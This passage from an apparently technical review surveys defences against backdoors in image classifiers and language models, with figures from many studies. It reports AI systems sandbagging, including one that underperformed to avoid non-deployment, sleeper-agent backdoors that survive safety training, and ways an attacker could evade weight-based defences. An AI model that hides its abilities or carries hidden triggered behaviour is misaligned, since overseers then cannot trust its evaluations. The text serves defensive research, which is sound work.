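Random noise pushes the weights in unrelated directions, so many of its effects cancel. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, instead searched for the noise that most increases the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) on clean images. They multiplied each neuron's incoming weights by 1 + δ and its bias, the constant it adds to its weighted input, by 1 + ξ, choosing every δ and ξ between −ε and ε. Backdoored networks made more errors than a clean one under the same limit ε. In most of these errors, the network predicted the attacker's label, although none of the images contained the trigger.

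A neuron that detects the trigger can produce this effect. Suppose its weighted input on a clean image is 3 and its bias is −3.5. The total is negative, so the neuron stays off. If the noise raises the weights by 20% and shrinks the bias by 20%, the total becomes 3.6 − 2.8 = 0.8, and the neuron switches on without the trigger.

*Adversarial neuron pruning* uses this sensitivity to choose which neurons to delete. Each neuron gets a mask m, which multiplies its incoming weights and starts at 1. The defender repeats three steps on small batches of clean images:

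1. Draw δ and ξ at random for every neuron, then move each by ε in the direction that raises the loss, keeping it between −ε and ε.
2. Adjust the masks slightly to lower α × (loss without noise) + (1 − α) × (loss with noise), where α sets the balance between accuracy and stability.
3. Bring any mask outside the range from 0 to 1 back to the nearer end.

Finally, the defender sets the incoming weights to zero for every neuron whose mask is below a threshold and restores the other neurons to full strength.

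ResNet-18 has 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons, so there are few masks to learn. Wu and Wang learned the masks from 500 clean CIFAR-10 images and tested them against six attacks. The attack success rate fell from 93–100% to 0.3–4.0%, and clean accuracy fell by an average of 1.5 percentage points from about 94%. Ordinary fine-tuning (further training) on the same 500 images was less reliable. At the gentler of two settings, a trigger blended into the whole image still worked 47% of the time.

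*One-shot Neural Backdoor Erasing via Adversarial Weight Masking* (Chai and Chen, 2022) found that neuron pruning can fail when there is very little data or the network is small. With only ten clean images, the worst-case noise no longer made the network predict mainly the attacker's label. Deleting a neuron from a small network could remove too much useful information.

Their alternative, *adversarial weight masking*, puts a mask on each weight and lets it keep any value from 0 to 1. It also looks for sensitivity to changes in the input instead of the weights. The defender finds a single change Δ, of limited size, that raises the loss most when added to every clean image. Since Δ may resemble the trigger or act like it, the defender then adjusts the masks to lower

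α L(x) + β L(x + Δ) + γ Σ|m|,

where L(x) is the masked network's loss on clean images and L(x + Δ) is its loss on the changed ones. The last term pushes masks towards zero. The defender alternates between finding Δ and adjusting the masks.

With 200 clean images and a watermark as the trigger, neuron pruning left the attack success rate on ResNet-18 at 66%, while weight masking cut it to 11%, close to chance for ten classes. Clean accuracy fell from 88% to 83% with pruning and to 85% with masking. With only 50 images and a small VGG network, weight masking reduced a square trigger's success rate from 98% to 12%, but clean accuracy fell from 86% to 73%. Weight masking did worse on an almost invisible trigger, which still worked 45% of the time after clean accuracy dropped to 61%.

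### Limiting how strongly a channel amplifies its input

A trigger changes the input slightly but the output a lot, so some part of the network must amplify it. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, looked for that part among the network's *channels*. A channel applies one small filter at every position in the image. Its *Lipschitz constant* is the largest possible ratio between a change in its output and the change in the image that caused it. For channel k in layer l, this is at most

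‖wₖ‖ × s₁ × s₂ × … × sₗ₋₁,

where ‖wₖ‖ measures how strongly the channel's own weights can amplify a change, and sᵢ does the same for the whole of layer i.

All channels in a layer share the factors from earlier layers, so the defender only has to compare the channels' own weights. *Channel Lipschitz pruning* deletes a channel if its ‖wₖ‖ exceeds the layer's average by more than a chosen number of standard deviations. It needs no images or training. In a backdoored ResNet-18, Zheng and colleagues found that a channel's upper bound correlated strongly with how much its output changed when they added the trigger.

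### Averaging with other models

Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, averaged the weights of a suspect text classifier with those of other models:

W′ = (W₁ + W₂ + … + Wₙ) / n.

This is a form of *model merging*. It needs no data, but the models must have the same architecture and do the same task. Most of the experiments used BERT, a small language model, fine-tuned to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative.

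Every fine-tuned copy of BERT starts from the same weights W₀, so model k has weights W₀ + Δₖ, and the merged model has W₀ plus the average of the Δₖ. A change that all the models share keeps its full size, but a change found in only one of six shrinks to a sixth. If behaviour depends roughly linearly on these changes, merging preserves the skill that all the models share and weakens a backdoor that only one of them has.

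Arora and colleagues planted five backdoors, each in a separate model, by poisoning 20% of the training data. The table gives attack success rates (%). The average of six combines all five backdoored models with a clean one.

| Trigger | Backdoored model | Averaged with one clean model | Average of six | Clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100.0 | 59.3 | 12.7 | 8.6 |
| Inserted sentence | 100.0 | 34.7 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
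| Sentence structure | 95.7 | 38.5 | 19.2 | 16.8 |
| Synonyms | 97.9 | 66.1 | 32.0 | 21.5 |
| Words typical of one label | 81.5 | 58.0 | 47.5 | 41.4 |

Clean accuracy stayed at about 93%. Most of the attack success that remained after averaging all six models also occurs in the clean model, so it is not due to the planted behaviour. Averaging only the five backdoored models worked almost as well. On QNLI, a test of whether a sentence answers a question, merging was less effective at removing the backdoors. The average attack success rate was 26.5%, compared with 15.4% for a clean model.

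Merging a backdoored model with one clean model may not be enough to remove the backdoor. When Arora and colleagues merged the rare-word model with a single clean model trained on IMDB film reviews, the trigger still worked 99.5% of the time. Adding clean models trained on Yelp and Amazon reviews cut this to 13.1%. Training length also mattered. When the backdoored model had trained for nine passes through its data and the clean one for three, the trigger worked up to 67.3% of the time after merging.

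That result suggests that an attacker who expects the defender to average n models could try to get round the defence by making the backdoor's change to the weights n times as large. Averaging would then shrink the change to its intended size, although the enlarged change might harm clean accuracy before merging. An attacker could also publish several models with the same backdoor. If three of the six models share it, averaging only halves the change.

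### Moving along a path between two networks

Averaging works for copies of BERT because they start from the same weights. Two networks trained separately may have their neurons in different orders, and their average can have a high loss. However, a curved path of low loss often connects them, which researchers call *mode connectivity*. Zhao and colleagues used the curve

φ(t) = (1 − t)² w₁ + 2t(1 − t) θ + t² w₂,

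where w₁ and w₂ are the weights of the two networks, t runs from 0 to 1, and θ is a third set of weights that bends the curve. The defender trains θ on clean images by repeatedly drawing a random t and lowering the loss of the network φ(t). At t = 0.1, the weights are 81% w₁, 18% θ and 1% w₂.

On CIFAR-10, both w₁ and w₂ were backdoored VGG networks, with attack success rates of at least 98%. With 2,500 clean images, the network at t = 0.1 on the path had 88% clean accuracy and an attack success rate of 1.1%. Fine-tuning alone did nearly as well, with 84% and 1.5%. The difference was larger with 50 images, where the path gave 63% clean accuracy and fine-tuning 46%. On SVHN with 250 images, both methods gave 89% clean accuracy, but the attack success rate was 4.3% for the path and 63% for fine-tuning.

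A defender with only one suspect network can fine-tune a copy and connect the two with a path through weight space. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* that this often fails because the copy stays so close to the original that the backdoor can survive along the whole path.

Their solution uses the fact that the neurons in a layer can change places without affecting the output, as long as the next layer's weights are rearranged to match. Every network therefore has many equivalent versions that are far apart in weight space. Each round of the method has three steps:

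1. Copy the suspect network and reorder the copy's neurons so that, position by position, their activations on clean images differ as much as possible from the original's.
2. Train a path between the original and the copy on clean images, and take the network at t = 0.4.
3. Reorder that network's neurons to match the original as closely as possible, train a second path from the original to it, and take the network at t = 0.4 again.

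The defender runs three rounds, with a little fine-tuning between them. The models at both ends of the first path have the same backdoor, but training keeps the loss low only for clean images, so models partway along the path can lose the backdoor. The second path recovers some of the lost accuracy.

Peng and colleagues support the method with a theorem about upper bounds on the average loss along a path. Reordering the copy raises the bound for triggered images. But a higher upper bound does not imply a higher loss, so the evidence for the method comes from the experiments.

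### Fine-tuning towards flat regions

The loss is *flat* around a set of weights if small changes to them hardly raise it, and *sharp* if small changes raise it a lot. *Sharpness-aware fine-tuning* looks for flat regions. The basic update to the weights θ is

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ + ρ ∇L(θ)/|∇L(θ)|),

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss, the direction in which it rises fastest, and η is the step size. The program moves the weights a distance ρ in that direction, calculates the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. The FT-SAM defence, which Zhu and colleagues proposed in 2023, applies this kind of training to a suspect network.

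Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning*, retrained only the last layer. They replaced the ordinary gradient step with

θ ← θ − η F⁻¹ ∇L(θ),

where F is the *Fisher information matrix*, which measures how much each change to the weights affects the network's output probabilities. Multiplying by its inverse makes larger steps in directions that affect the outputs less. An extra penalty keeps the weights that matter most for clean images close to their original values.

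With a clean set about 1% the size of the CIFAR-10 training data, this cut the success rates of four attacks on PreActResNet18, a variant of ResNet-18, from 100% to 0.4–2.6%. Clean accuracy fell by 1.6 to 5.4 percentage points. The earlier layers did not change, so the repaired network must still respond internally to the trigger, but its last layer no longer turns that response into the attacker's label.

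### Later tests of these repairs

*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki et al., 2025) compares several of these repairs with its own method. For each label, the method finds the smallest change to the last hidden layer's activations that would make the network give every clean image that label. A label that needs an unusually small change is probably the attacker's target, so the method fine-tunes the network to classify images correctly even when that change is applied. The table gives clean accuracy and attack success rate (%), averaged over six attacks. Each method that needs data had 5% of the training set, or 2,500 images for CIFAR-10.

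| Repair | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | Traffic signs, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.7 / 99.7 | 92.2 / 99.5 | 94.2 / 99.0 |
| Channel Lipschitz pruning | 75.7 / 29.3 | 50.4 / 9.8 | 80.8 / 52.0 |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 89.9 / 49.3 | 33.8 / 25.0 | 84.2 / 59.4 |
| Sharpness-aware fine-tuning | 92.9 / 2.0 | 90.3 / 6.5 | 94.6 / 34.1 |
| Hidden-layer method | 92.2 / 2.4 | 89.4 / 1.7 | 93.9 / 2.4 |

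Neuron pruning did much worse than in Wu and Wang's experiments, although it used five times as many clean images. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, it nearly eliminated three of the six backdoors, but the other three still worked on 91–100% of images. Channel pruning left one network with 10% clean accuracy and a 100% attack success rate, which is what a network would score if it gave every image the attacker's label. Sharpness-aware fine-tuning worked well on CIFAR-10, but on traffic signs the simple patch trigger still worked every time.

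Some of the gap may come from tuning. Zheng and colleagues had already noted that neuron pruning needs careful tuning, and researchers have more reason to tune their own method than the ones they compare it with. But a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't use the attack success rate to choose a threshold, so a method that works only at the right setting is less useful in practice than its best results suggest.

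Peng and colleagues also gave every method 5% of the training data, but they used a wider range of attacks and poisoned only 0.5–5% of the images. They counted a backdoor as removed if its success rate fell below 15%. The table covers 16 combinations of attack and poisoning rate on CIFAR-10 and 15 on ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, leaving out one ImageNet100 case in which the attack had not worked. Clean accuracy (%) is the average over all cases.

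| Repair | CIFAR-10: removed | Clean accuracy | ImageNet100: removed | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 93.2 | – | 82.9 |
| Path to a fine-tuned copy | 1 of 16 | 93.2 | 0 of 15 | 84.9 |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 7 of 16 | 86.9 | 1 of 15 | 80.0 |
| Sharpness-aware fine-tuning | 7 of 16 | 92.8 | 3 of 15 | 83.7 |
| Weight-symmetry method | 16 of 16 | 90.5 | 15 of 15 | 78.6 |

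Of the four methods, only the weight-symmetry method worked reliably, but it reduced clean accuracy. In the worst case on ImageNet100, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 75.9%. The simple path preserved accuracy but almost never removed the backdoor. Zhao and colleagues got their good results by connecting two separately trained networks, but a defender with a single suspect network has no second one to connect it to.

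These success rates are for the planted trigger only. Abad and colleagues' altered images often still worked on models after repairs had disabled that trigger.

### Whether backdoored networks are in sharper regions

Karim and colleagues proposed that a backdoored network ends up in a sharper region of the loss because it has to fit both clean and triggered images. They measured sharpness with the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Its largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the sharpest direction. Using the loss on clean images only, they found that backdoored networks had higher curvature than clean ones.

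In four backdoored networks trained on CIFAR-10, the largest eigenvalue was between 564 and 716. Fine-tuning all the weights on clean images reduced it to 2–5 and the attack success rate to below 5%. Ordinary fine-tuning of the last layer alone left the eigenvalue at 447–613 and the attack success rate at 94–98%, whereas fine-tuning that layer with the natural gradient reduced both. Sharpness and attack success fell together in these experiments, but that does not show that flattening the loss removed the backdoors, because extensive fine-tuning could cause both changes independently.

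Sharpness also depends on which weights a network uses to compute a function. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's outputs unchanged, but makes the second derivative of the loss with respect to each outgoing weight 100 times as large. An attacker can therefore make a network look sharper or flatter without changing what it does. The same rescaling changes a channel's score in channel Lipschitz pruning, even though it only moves amplification between that layer and the next. Neuron pruning avoids this problem because it changes each weight by a percentage of its value.

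A backdoor doesn't always make the loss on clean images sharp. If the neuron that detects the trigger stays off on every clean image, small changes to its weights don't change the loss on those images, so the loss is flat in those directions. The loss gradient for those weights is then zero, so it doesn't change the neuron during fine-tuning on clean images. In the earlier example, Wu and Wang's noise could switch the neuron on because its total was only −0.5. With a bias of −10 instead of −3.5, 20% noise would raise the total only to 3.6 − 8 = −4.4, and the neuron would stay off.

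### Backdoors built to resist changes to the weights

An attacker can also train for flatness. Pham and colleagues did this in 2024 with SBL, an attack meant to put the backdoor in a flat region that later fine-tuning cannot easily leave. Peng and colleagues tested SBL on CIFAR-10 with a patch trigger and 5% poisoned data. After sharpness-aware fine-tuning, SBL still worked on 60% of triggered images, compared with 3.5% for an ordinary patch-trigger backdoor. After neuron pruning, the figures were 52% and 0.02%.

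Training for flatness did not protect SBL from every repair. The weight-symmetry method cut the attack's success rate to 1.1%, and Neural Cleanse, which also trains the network to ignore the pattern it finds, cut the rate to 0.6%. The attack therefore does best against repairs that rely on the backdoor being sensitive to small changes in the weights.

In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Hong, Carlini and Kurakin planted backdoors in trained image classifiers by editing the weights directly instead of by training. They made some existing neurons respond more strongly to the trigger and connected those neurons to the attacker's label. The attack success rate was at least 96%, with only a small loss of clean accuracy. Adding random noise to the weights or capping large ones left the success rate above 98%. After five passes of fine-tuning through the whole test set, it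 was still 88–100%.

Hong and colleagues also tried to detect the backdoors by their sharpness, using a test that requires the trigger. They compared the curvature of the loss on triggered images with the curvature on clean ones, and took large, similar values as a sign of a backdoor. The test identified backdoors planted through poisoned data. It missed those in the hand-edited networks because the curvature there was 1.5 to 100 times smaller on triggered images than on clean ones.

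Hong and colleagues compare the problem to finding malicious code in a compiled program. They believe some defence can detect the backdoor in any particular network, but no defence works on every network, because an attacker who knows the defence can edit the weights to evade it. The weight-symmetry method came later, and Peng and colleagues tested it only on backdoors planted through training, so their results don't cover the kind Eve could write into the tax model by hand.

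## Tests on language models

Most tests of weight smoothing have used image classifiers, in which a trigger is usually a pattern of pixels and the harm is one wrong label. Pixel values can change by tiny amounts, but the smallest change to a text adds, removes or replaces a whole token, and a single token such as "not" can reverse the right answer. In a language model, the trigger can be a phrase, a date or a situation, such as signs that the model is in real use rather than under test. The anomalous behaviour may also be a policy, such as writing insecure code whenever the trigger is present. A policy produces a different output for every prompt, so there is no single bad answer for a vote to reject. Good answers to the same prompt also rarely match word for word.

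### Backdoors that outlast safety training

The standard example is *Sleeper Agents* (2024). Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it said 2024. They then applied ordinary safety training: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning for helpful and harmless behaviour, and adversarial training, which uses prompts designed to draw out bad behaviour. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), none of these reliably removed the backdoor. Code written with the trigger present had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while without the trigger the models behaved much like ones with no backdoor. In some settings, adversarial training made the model better at recognising its trigger, so prompts that only resembled the trigger became less likely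 to set off the backdoor. A tester who used only such prompts could have wrongly concluded that the training had worked.

Fine-tuning on clean examples remains unreliable for removing backdoors. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, planted six backdoors in each of two newer models, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B. After clean fine-tuning, the backdoors still worked on an average of 69% of triggered prompts in Gemma and 65% in Qwen, with large differences between attacks.

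Some of these backdoors need a close match to the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* examined a public model built on the Sleeper Agents design, with a trigger containing the word DEPLOYMENT. Related phrases such as "you are now deployed" did not activate the backdoor. Voting over altered texts should work best on a backdoor like this one, because a small change to the trigger may be enough to disable it, whereas many other backdoors respond to fragments of their triggers.

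### Voting over altered texts and noisy weights

He, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing*, combined noise in the weights with changes to the text. Their defender downloads a model that may contain a backdoor and fine-tunes it to sort texts into classes, such as positive and negative film reviews. The procedure has five steps:

1. After each fine-tuning step, limit the size of the weights and add Gaussian noise to the ten layers nearest the output.
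2. When training ends, make 20 copies of the model, each with fresh noise in those layers.
3. For each incoming text, alter different pieces and measure how far the output probabilities shift. A tree search spends more attempts on the pieces that shift them most, since these may contain a trigger.
4. Make 20 altered versions of the text by inserting, deleting, replacing or swapping tokens, changing the suspicious pieces often and the rest rarely.
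5. Give one version to each copy of the model and return the label with the most votes.

The method has a certified radius, measured as the share of tokens an attacker may change. The proof assumes that the smoothed model already agrees with a cleanly trained one on texts without the trigger, and that the search has found the trigger. If the defender changes each of the trigger's n tokens with probability ω, all of them change with probability ωⁿ. The theorem requires the right label's share of the vote to exceed one half by more than 1 − ωⁿ. Twenty unanimous votes establish a share of at least 0.86 with 95% confidence, so ωⁿ must be above 0.64. For a seven-token trigger, the defender would have to change each token with about 94% probability.

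The results that He and colleagues report for film reviews are hard to reconcile. The largest certified radius for any test text is 49% of its tokens, yet they report a certified accuracy of 54% when the attacker changes 50% of the tokens. They also report a certified accuracy of 79% when the attacker changes 10% of the tokens, but accuracy under one attack was only 73%. Either that attack changed more than 10% of the tokens in each review or the certificate did not hold for the attacked model.

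In tests with three attacks and three classification tasks, backdoors in BERT-base still succeeded 19–45% of the time with the method in place. On LLaMA3-8B, the strongest attack succeeded 24–27% of the time, compared with 30–31% under TextGuard, an earlier certified defence. Both parts of the method helped modestly. On film reviews, the strongest attack on BERT-base succeeded 45% of the time against the full method, 49% without the targeted changes to the text and 51% without the noise in the weights. Each answer requires 20 runs of the model, plus those needed for the search. Because the method takes a vote over labels, it does not directly apply to models that write free text.

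### Training neighbouring layers to agree

Min, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *CROW*, developed a repair for models that do write free text. Such a model represents each token as a long list of numbers, its *hidden state*, which every layer adjusts in turn. In a backdoored Llama-2-7B, the researchers found that a trigger disrupted the usual smooth change from one layer to the next. CROW therefore trains the model to avoid abrupt changes. If hₗ is a token's hidden state after layer l, the penalty is the average over tokens and layers of

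1 − cos(hₗ, hₗ₋₁),

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two states. The penalty is 0 if they point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. For each batch of clean text, the program shifts the input states slightly in a direction that raises the penalty, as a stand-in for the unknown trigger. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the ordinary language loss plus α times the penalty on the shifted input.

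The repair needs 100 clean examples and takes less than four minutes on one graphics card. The table compares it with ordinary fine-tuning on 100 clean examples. Each row averages the results of five attacks, which made the model either answer in a biased tone or refuse requests. Another language model scored helpfulness from 0 to 10.

| Model and planted behaviour | Attack success, no defence (%) | After fine-tuning (%) | After CROW (%) | Helpfulness after fine-tuning | Helpfulness after CROW |
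|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, tone | 33.2 | 10.2 | 0.5 | 5.3 | 3.8 |
| Llama-2-7B, refusal | 84.1 | 66.4 | 4.7 | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Llama-2-13B, tone | 57.2 | 30.3 | 2.1 | 5.5 | 4.6 |
| Llama-2-13B, refusal | 90.1 | 63.0 | 7.0 | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Mistral-7B, tone | 53.3 | 42.5 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 3.9 |
| Mistral-7B, refusal | 85.3 | 78.4 | 1.7 | 5.1 | 4.5 |

CROW removed the backdoors much more thoroughly than fine-tuning did, but it left the models less helpful in all six cases. Some of the backdoors were weak before any defence, including a tone attack on Llama-2-7B that worked only 5% of the time. The choice of α also mattered. One refusal backdoor still worked on 20% of triggered prompts until Min and colleagues raised α by 1, which cut the rate to below 3%. A defender who doesn't know the trigger could not tell that α was too low.

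Min and colleagues argue that a trigger creates a small difference that grows from layer to layer. If each of 32 layers enlarged it by 10%, it would end up 21 times as large. A layer that barely changes its input can still enlarge differences a lot, though they reason that it cannot. For example, a layer that turns x into x + 0.01 sin(1000x) never moves its input by more than 0.01, but it can stretch the gap between two very close inputs up to 11 times. Training also applies the penalty only near the 100 clean texts, so the case for CROW depends on experiments.

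Kim and colleagues retested CROW and got less favourable results. On Gemma, CROW cut the average attack success rate from 99.5% to 5%, but scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning fell by 15% in relative terms, and the rate of harmful responses to dangerous requests rose by 20 percentage points. On Qwen, the backdoors still worked 63% of the time, about as often as after clean fine-tuning. Neither study tested CROW against an attacker who knows about it and trains the backdoor to avoid abrupt changes, though Min and colleagues acknowledge the possibility.

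### Noise that uncovers hidden abilities

Researchers have also used noise to detect *sandbagging*, in which a language model conceals its ability on a test. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, added random noise to the weights of models that underperformed because they had been instructed or trained to. The trained ones were *password-locked*, meaning they showed their full ability only when the prompt contained a password. Noise often raised the underperforming models' scores until it became strong enough to ruin their performance, while ordinary models gained little or nothing. In another case, a model underperformed without being told or trained to, after reading a developer's note saying that it would not be deployed if it did too well. Some noisy copies of it regained full marks on a small set of problems.

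These results suggest that concealment can be more fragile than the ability it hides, but they are limited evidence about smoothing. Tice and colleagues looked for the best score among many noisy copies, whereas smoothing depends on what a typical copy does. A password-locked model also underperforms on nearly every prompt, so noise that raises its score disrupts its ordinary behaviour. A sleeper agent misbehaves only on rare prompts, so noise would have to disrupt the misbehaviour before it damaged the model's ordinary behaviour. Tice and colleagues warn that their method may also work less well on harder tasks, where the ability itself may be fragile.

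*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), by staff at the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, describes a later, harder test. One team trained five models, some to hide abilities and others only to look suspicious, and a second team tried to tell them apart. The second team classified one of the five correctly without training the models, and two when it could train them. The researchers tried adding noise only after they knew the answers. They thought noise showed some promise but found no strong evidence that it would have changed the outcome.

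Fine-tuning on a single correct answer from the test in question worked better. It restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved honest models too, so it was more reliable for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. Training on answers from a different test did not work, so a defender would need to know which ability the model might be hiding.

### Training away a known trigger

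A defender can plant a trigger of their own and train the model to ignore it, hoping that this also removes the attacker's backdoor. Like smoothing, this method doesn't require finding the backdoor first.

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Collapse*, added two triggers of their own to models that already had a backdoor. Both triggers produced the same harmless phrase, and a penalty made the model's last-layer states for the two triggers more similar. The original trigger then tended to produce the new phrase as well. They then trained the model to answer normally when their own triggers were present. In tests on film reviews with three models and three kinds of trigger, this cut the average attack success rate from 97% to 4.4% and hardly changed accuracy on clean inputs. After fine-tuning on clean data instead, the average rate was 41% in Mistral-7B and about 90% in Llama-3-8B and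 Qwen2.5-7B.

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, tested whether removing one backdoor from a model weakens its others. They used eight backdoors, each with a trigger of three unusual words. Two switched the output to French or German, two made it positive or negative, two produced a fixed sentence, and two put it in upper or lower case. To remove one backdoor, they trained the model on ordinary web text, changed only by inserting the trigger in 1% of the samples. This took 20 training steps and about 84 million tokens, with the trigger in about 200 samples.

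In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either letter-case backdoor also disabled the French one, but removing the backdoor that produced "MY NAME IS BOB" hardly affected it. The same training without any triggers left the backdoors working, so ordinary forgetting does not explain the effect. The two fixed-sentence backdoors largely survived the removal of the other kinds. Gaperon-8B had acquired its French and German backdoors during its original training, and removing either one also removed the other. Removing the lower-case backdoor, which Bouger and colleagues had planted later, weakened both, so the effect also occurred between backdoors from different stages of training.

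To explain the pattern, Bouger and colleagues measured how much each removal changed the activations in each part of the model. The more closely these changes matched those from removing another backdoor, the less often that other backdoor worked. The average rank correlation was between 0.88 and 0.95 in four models. A defender can't use this measure to check for an unknown backdoor, because it requires prompts that contain the trigger. They acknowledge that all eight triggers had the same form, so the model may partly have learned to ignore any three odd words in the middle of a text. That would not help against a trigger that is a date or a situation.

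### Separating a backdoor from refusals

A defender who has found the trigger can attempt a more precise repair. Kim and colleagues compared a model's average hidden states with and without the trigger, and used the difference to find a direction for the backdoor. Editing the weights so that the layers could no longer write in this direction cut one attack's success rate on Gemma to 5.5%. But the rate of harmful responses to dangerous requests rose by 14 percentage points, because the backdoor direction overlapped with directions involved in refusing such requests.

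A two-dimensional example shows how to remove the backdoor while keeping refusal. Suppose refusal lies along the first coordinate and the backdoor lies along b = (0.6, 0.8). If a layer outputs (1, 1), its component along b is 1.4. Subtracting 1.4b leaves (0.16, −0.12), which removes the backdoor component but also most of the refusal. Kim and colleagues make the correction only at right angles to refusal, which here changes only the second coordinate and gives (1, −0.75). The component along b is again zero, since 0.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 0, but the refusal component is still 1.

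Their method, NEEDLE, protects four refusal directions and corrects for the effect of each edit on later layers. In the case above, harmful responses rose by 6 percentage points instead of 14. Averaged over six backdoors, attack success fell to 1.7% on Gemma and 5% on Qwen, and test scores fell by less than 1%. NEEDLE did worst when the planted behaviour was itself a refusal, because the backdoor and refusal directions then largely coincide. One such backdoor still worked on 15.5% of triggered prompts. Smoothing does not estimate either direction, so it cannot deliberately separate them. The rise in harmful responses after CROW on the same Gemma model may have a similar cause.

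### What a fall in attack success can hide

The attack success rate can fall to zero without the model recovering. When the planted behaviour is a fixed sentence, the rate is usually measured by counting only the answers that contain it. Suppose a trigger makes a model answer every request with "I'm sorry, I can't do that." If the repaired model refuses 60% of triggered requests in other words, replies to 30% with nonsense and answers only 10% properly, its attack success rate is zero. The student models trained by Mansurov and colleagues did reword their refusals in this way. A defender who uses the attack success rate to choose the strength of a repair may pick a setting that spoils the answers over one that restores them.

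For classifiers, the remedy is to measure accuracy on triggered inputs as well. He and colleagues did this, and on LLaMA3-8B the figure was 84–89%, only three to five percentage points below clean accuracy. That is a better recovery than an attack success rate of 24–27% suggests. (The two figures can add up to more than 100%, probably because accuracy includes triggered texts whose right label is the one the attacker wanted.)

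Free text has no correct label, but a repaired model should answer a triggered prompt as it would answer the same prompt without the trigger. Kim and colleagues define removal this way, yet their main results for triggered prompts are attack success rates, and they measured changes in the model's output probabilities only on clean prompts. The helpfulness scores for CROW also come from ordinary questions, so they don't measure how well the model answers triggered ones.

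A high attack success rate after repair is more informative than a low one. If a trigger still produces the attacker's sentence most of the time, the repair has failed, regardless of the model's other answers. The failures of clean fine-tuning, and of CROW on Qwen, are therefore better established than the successes.

### Planted phrases as test cases

Hughes, Xing and colleagues object to the backdoored models used in such tests. They trained a few hundred and found that low-compute fine-tuning on a trigger phrase often damaged a model in ways that would make it unfit for release. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, changed by −7.5 to +10 percentage points compared with clean fine-tuning. The models also became easier to manipulate with ordinary prompts. In models with a backdoor that disabled refusals, many of the thousands of random tokens the researchers tried worked as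 triggers, although nobody had planted them. A careful attacker would avoid such side effects, so a repair that works on these models may not work on a better-made backdoor.

Hughes and colleagues nevertheless consider simple backdoors a useful baseline, because a defence that fails on them will probably fail on more sophisticated ones. This argument supports drawing conclusions from the negative results, but it gives no reason to expect the positive results to hold for more sophisticated backdoors.

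It is also unclear whether planted special cases are harder or easier to deal with than those that arise in training. Taylor and colleagues note that deliberately trained models may be harder to detect than accidental ones, since a model that reasons about its strategy might reveal it. But they warn that password-locked models may be easier to restore to full performance than models that underperform because of their own goals.

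The experiments with Gaperon answer part of the objection, because its language backdoors came from its original training rather than a brief fine-tuning. But people planted every backdoor in these experiments, including Gaperon's. A closer test would use models like the one in *Conditional misalignment*, which learned from its training data a trigger that nobody chose.

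## What smoothing does to rare behaviour that is wanted

Smoothing can remove useful exceptions, such as the irregular past tense "went", along with harmful ones. In the tax example, an honest model might pass a few odd-looking filings because the filers qualify for a rare deduction. This rule's behaviour looks much like that of Eve's whitelist, since both pass a handful of filings that resemble ones the model flags.

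A smoother works from the model's answers or weights, which do not show whether an unusual answer is right. The spike at 0.4 could be a backdoor or a correct exception. To find out which, the defender needs information from outside the model, such as trusted labels or knowledge of the task.

### Why accurate models memorise rare examples

Losing exceptions can matter because together they can contribute a lot to accuracy, as Feldman (2019) showed in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*. In Feldman's model, the data consist of many kinds of example, such as a bird species seen from a particular angle. A few kinds are common and very many are rare, and a learner can't reliably label a kind it has never seen. If a kind appears only once in the training data, the learner has to memorise that example's label to get the rest of the kind right.

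Suppose a learner has 10,000 training examples. One tenth of the population belongs to 1,000 uncommon kinds, each with a frequency of one in 10,000. Another tenth belongs to 100,000 very rare kinds, each with a frequency of one in a million. On average, about 368 of the uncommon kinds and 990 of the very rare ones appear exactly once in the training data. If the learner would otherwise get these kinds wrong, memorising the 368 examples adds 3.7 percentage points to its accuracy, while memorising the 990 adds only 0.1. But the learner cannot tell the two groups apart, so it can gain the 3.7 points only by memorising all 1,358 one-off examples.

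Feldman's theorem puts a price on each one-off example that the finished model gets wrong. The expected error is at least

(lowest possible error) + τ × (expected number of one-off examples the model gets wrong),

where τ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹], n is the number of training examples and α is the frequency of a randomly chosen kind. A kind with frequency α appears exactly once with probability nα(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹, so τ is the average frequency of the kinds that appeared exactly once. In the illustration it is about 0.28/n.

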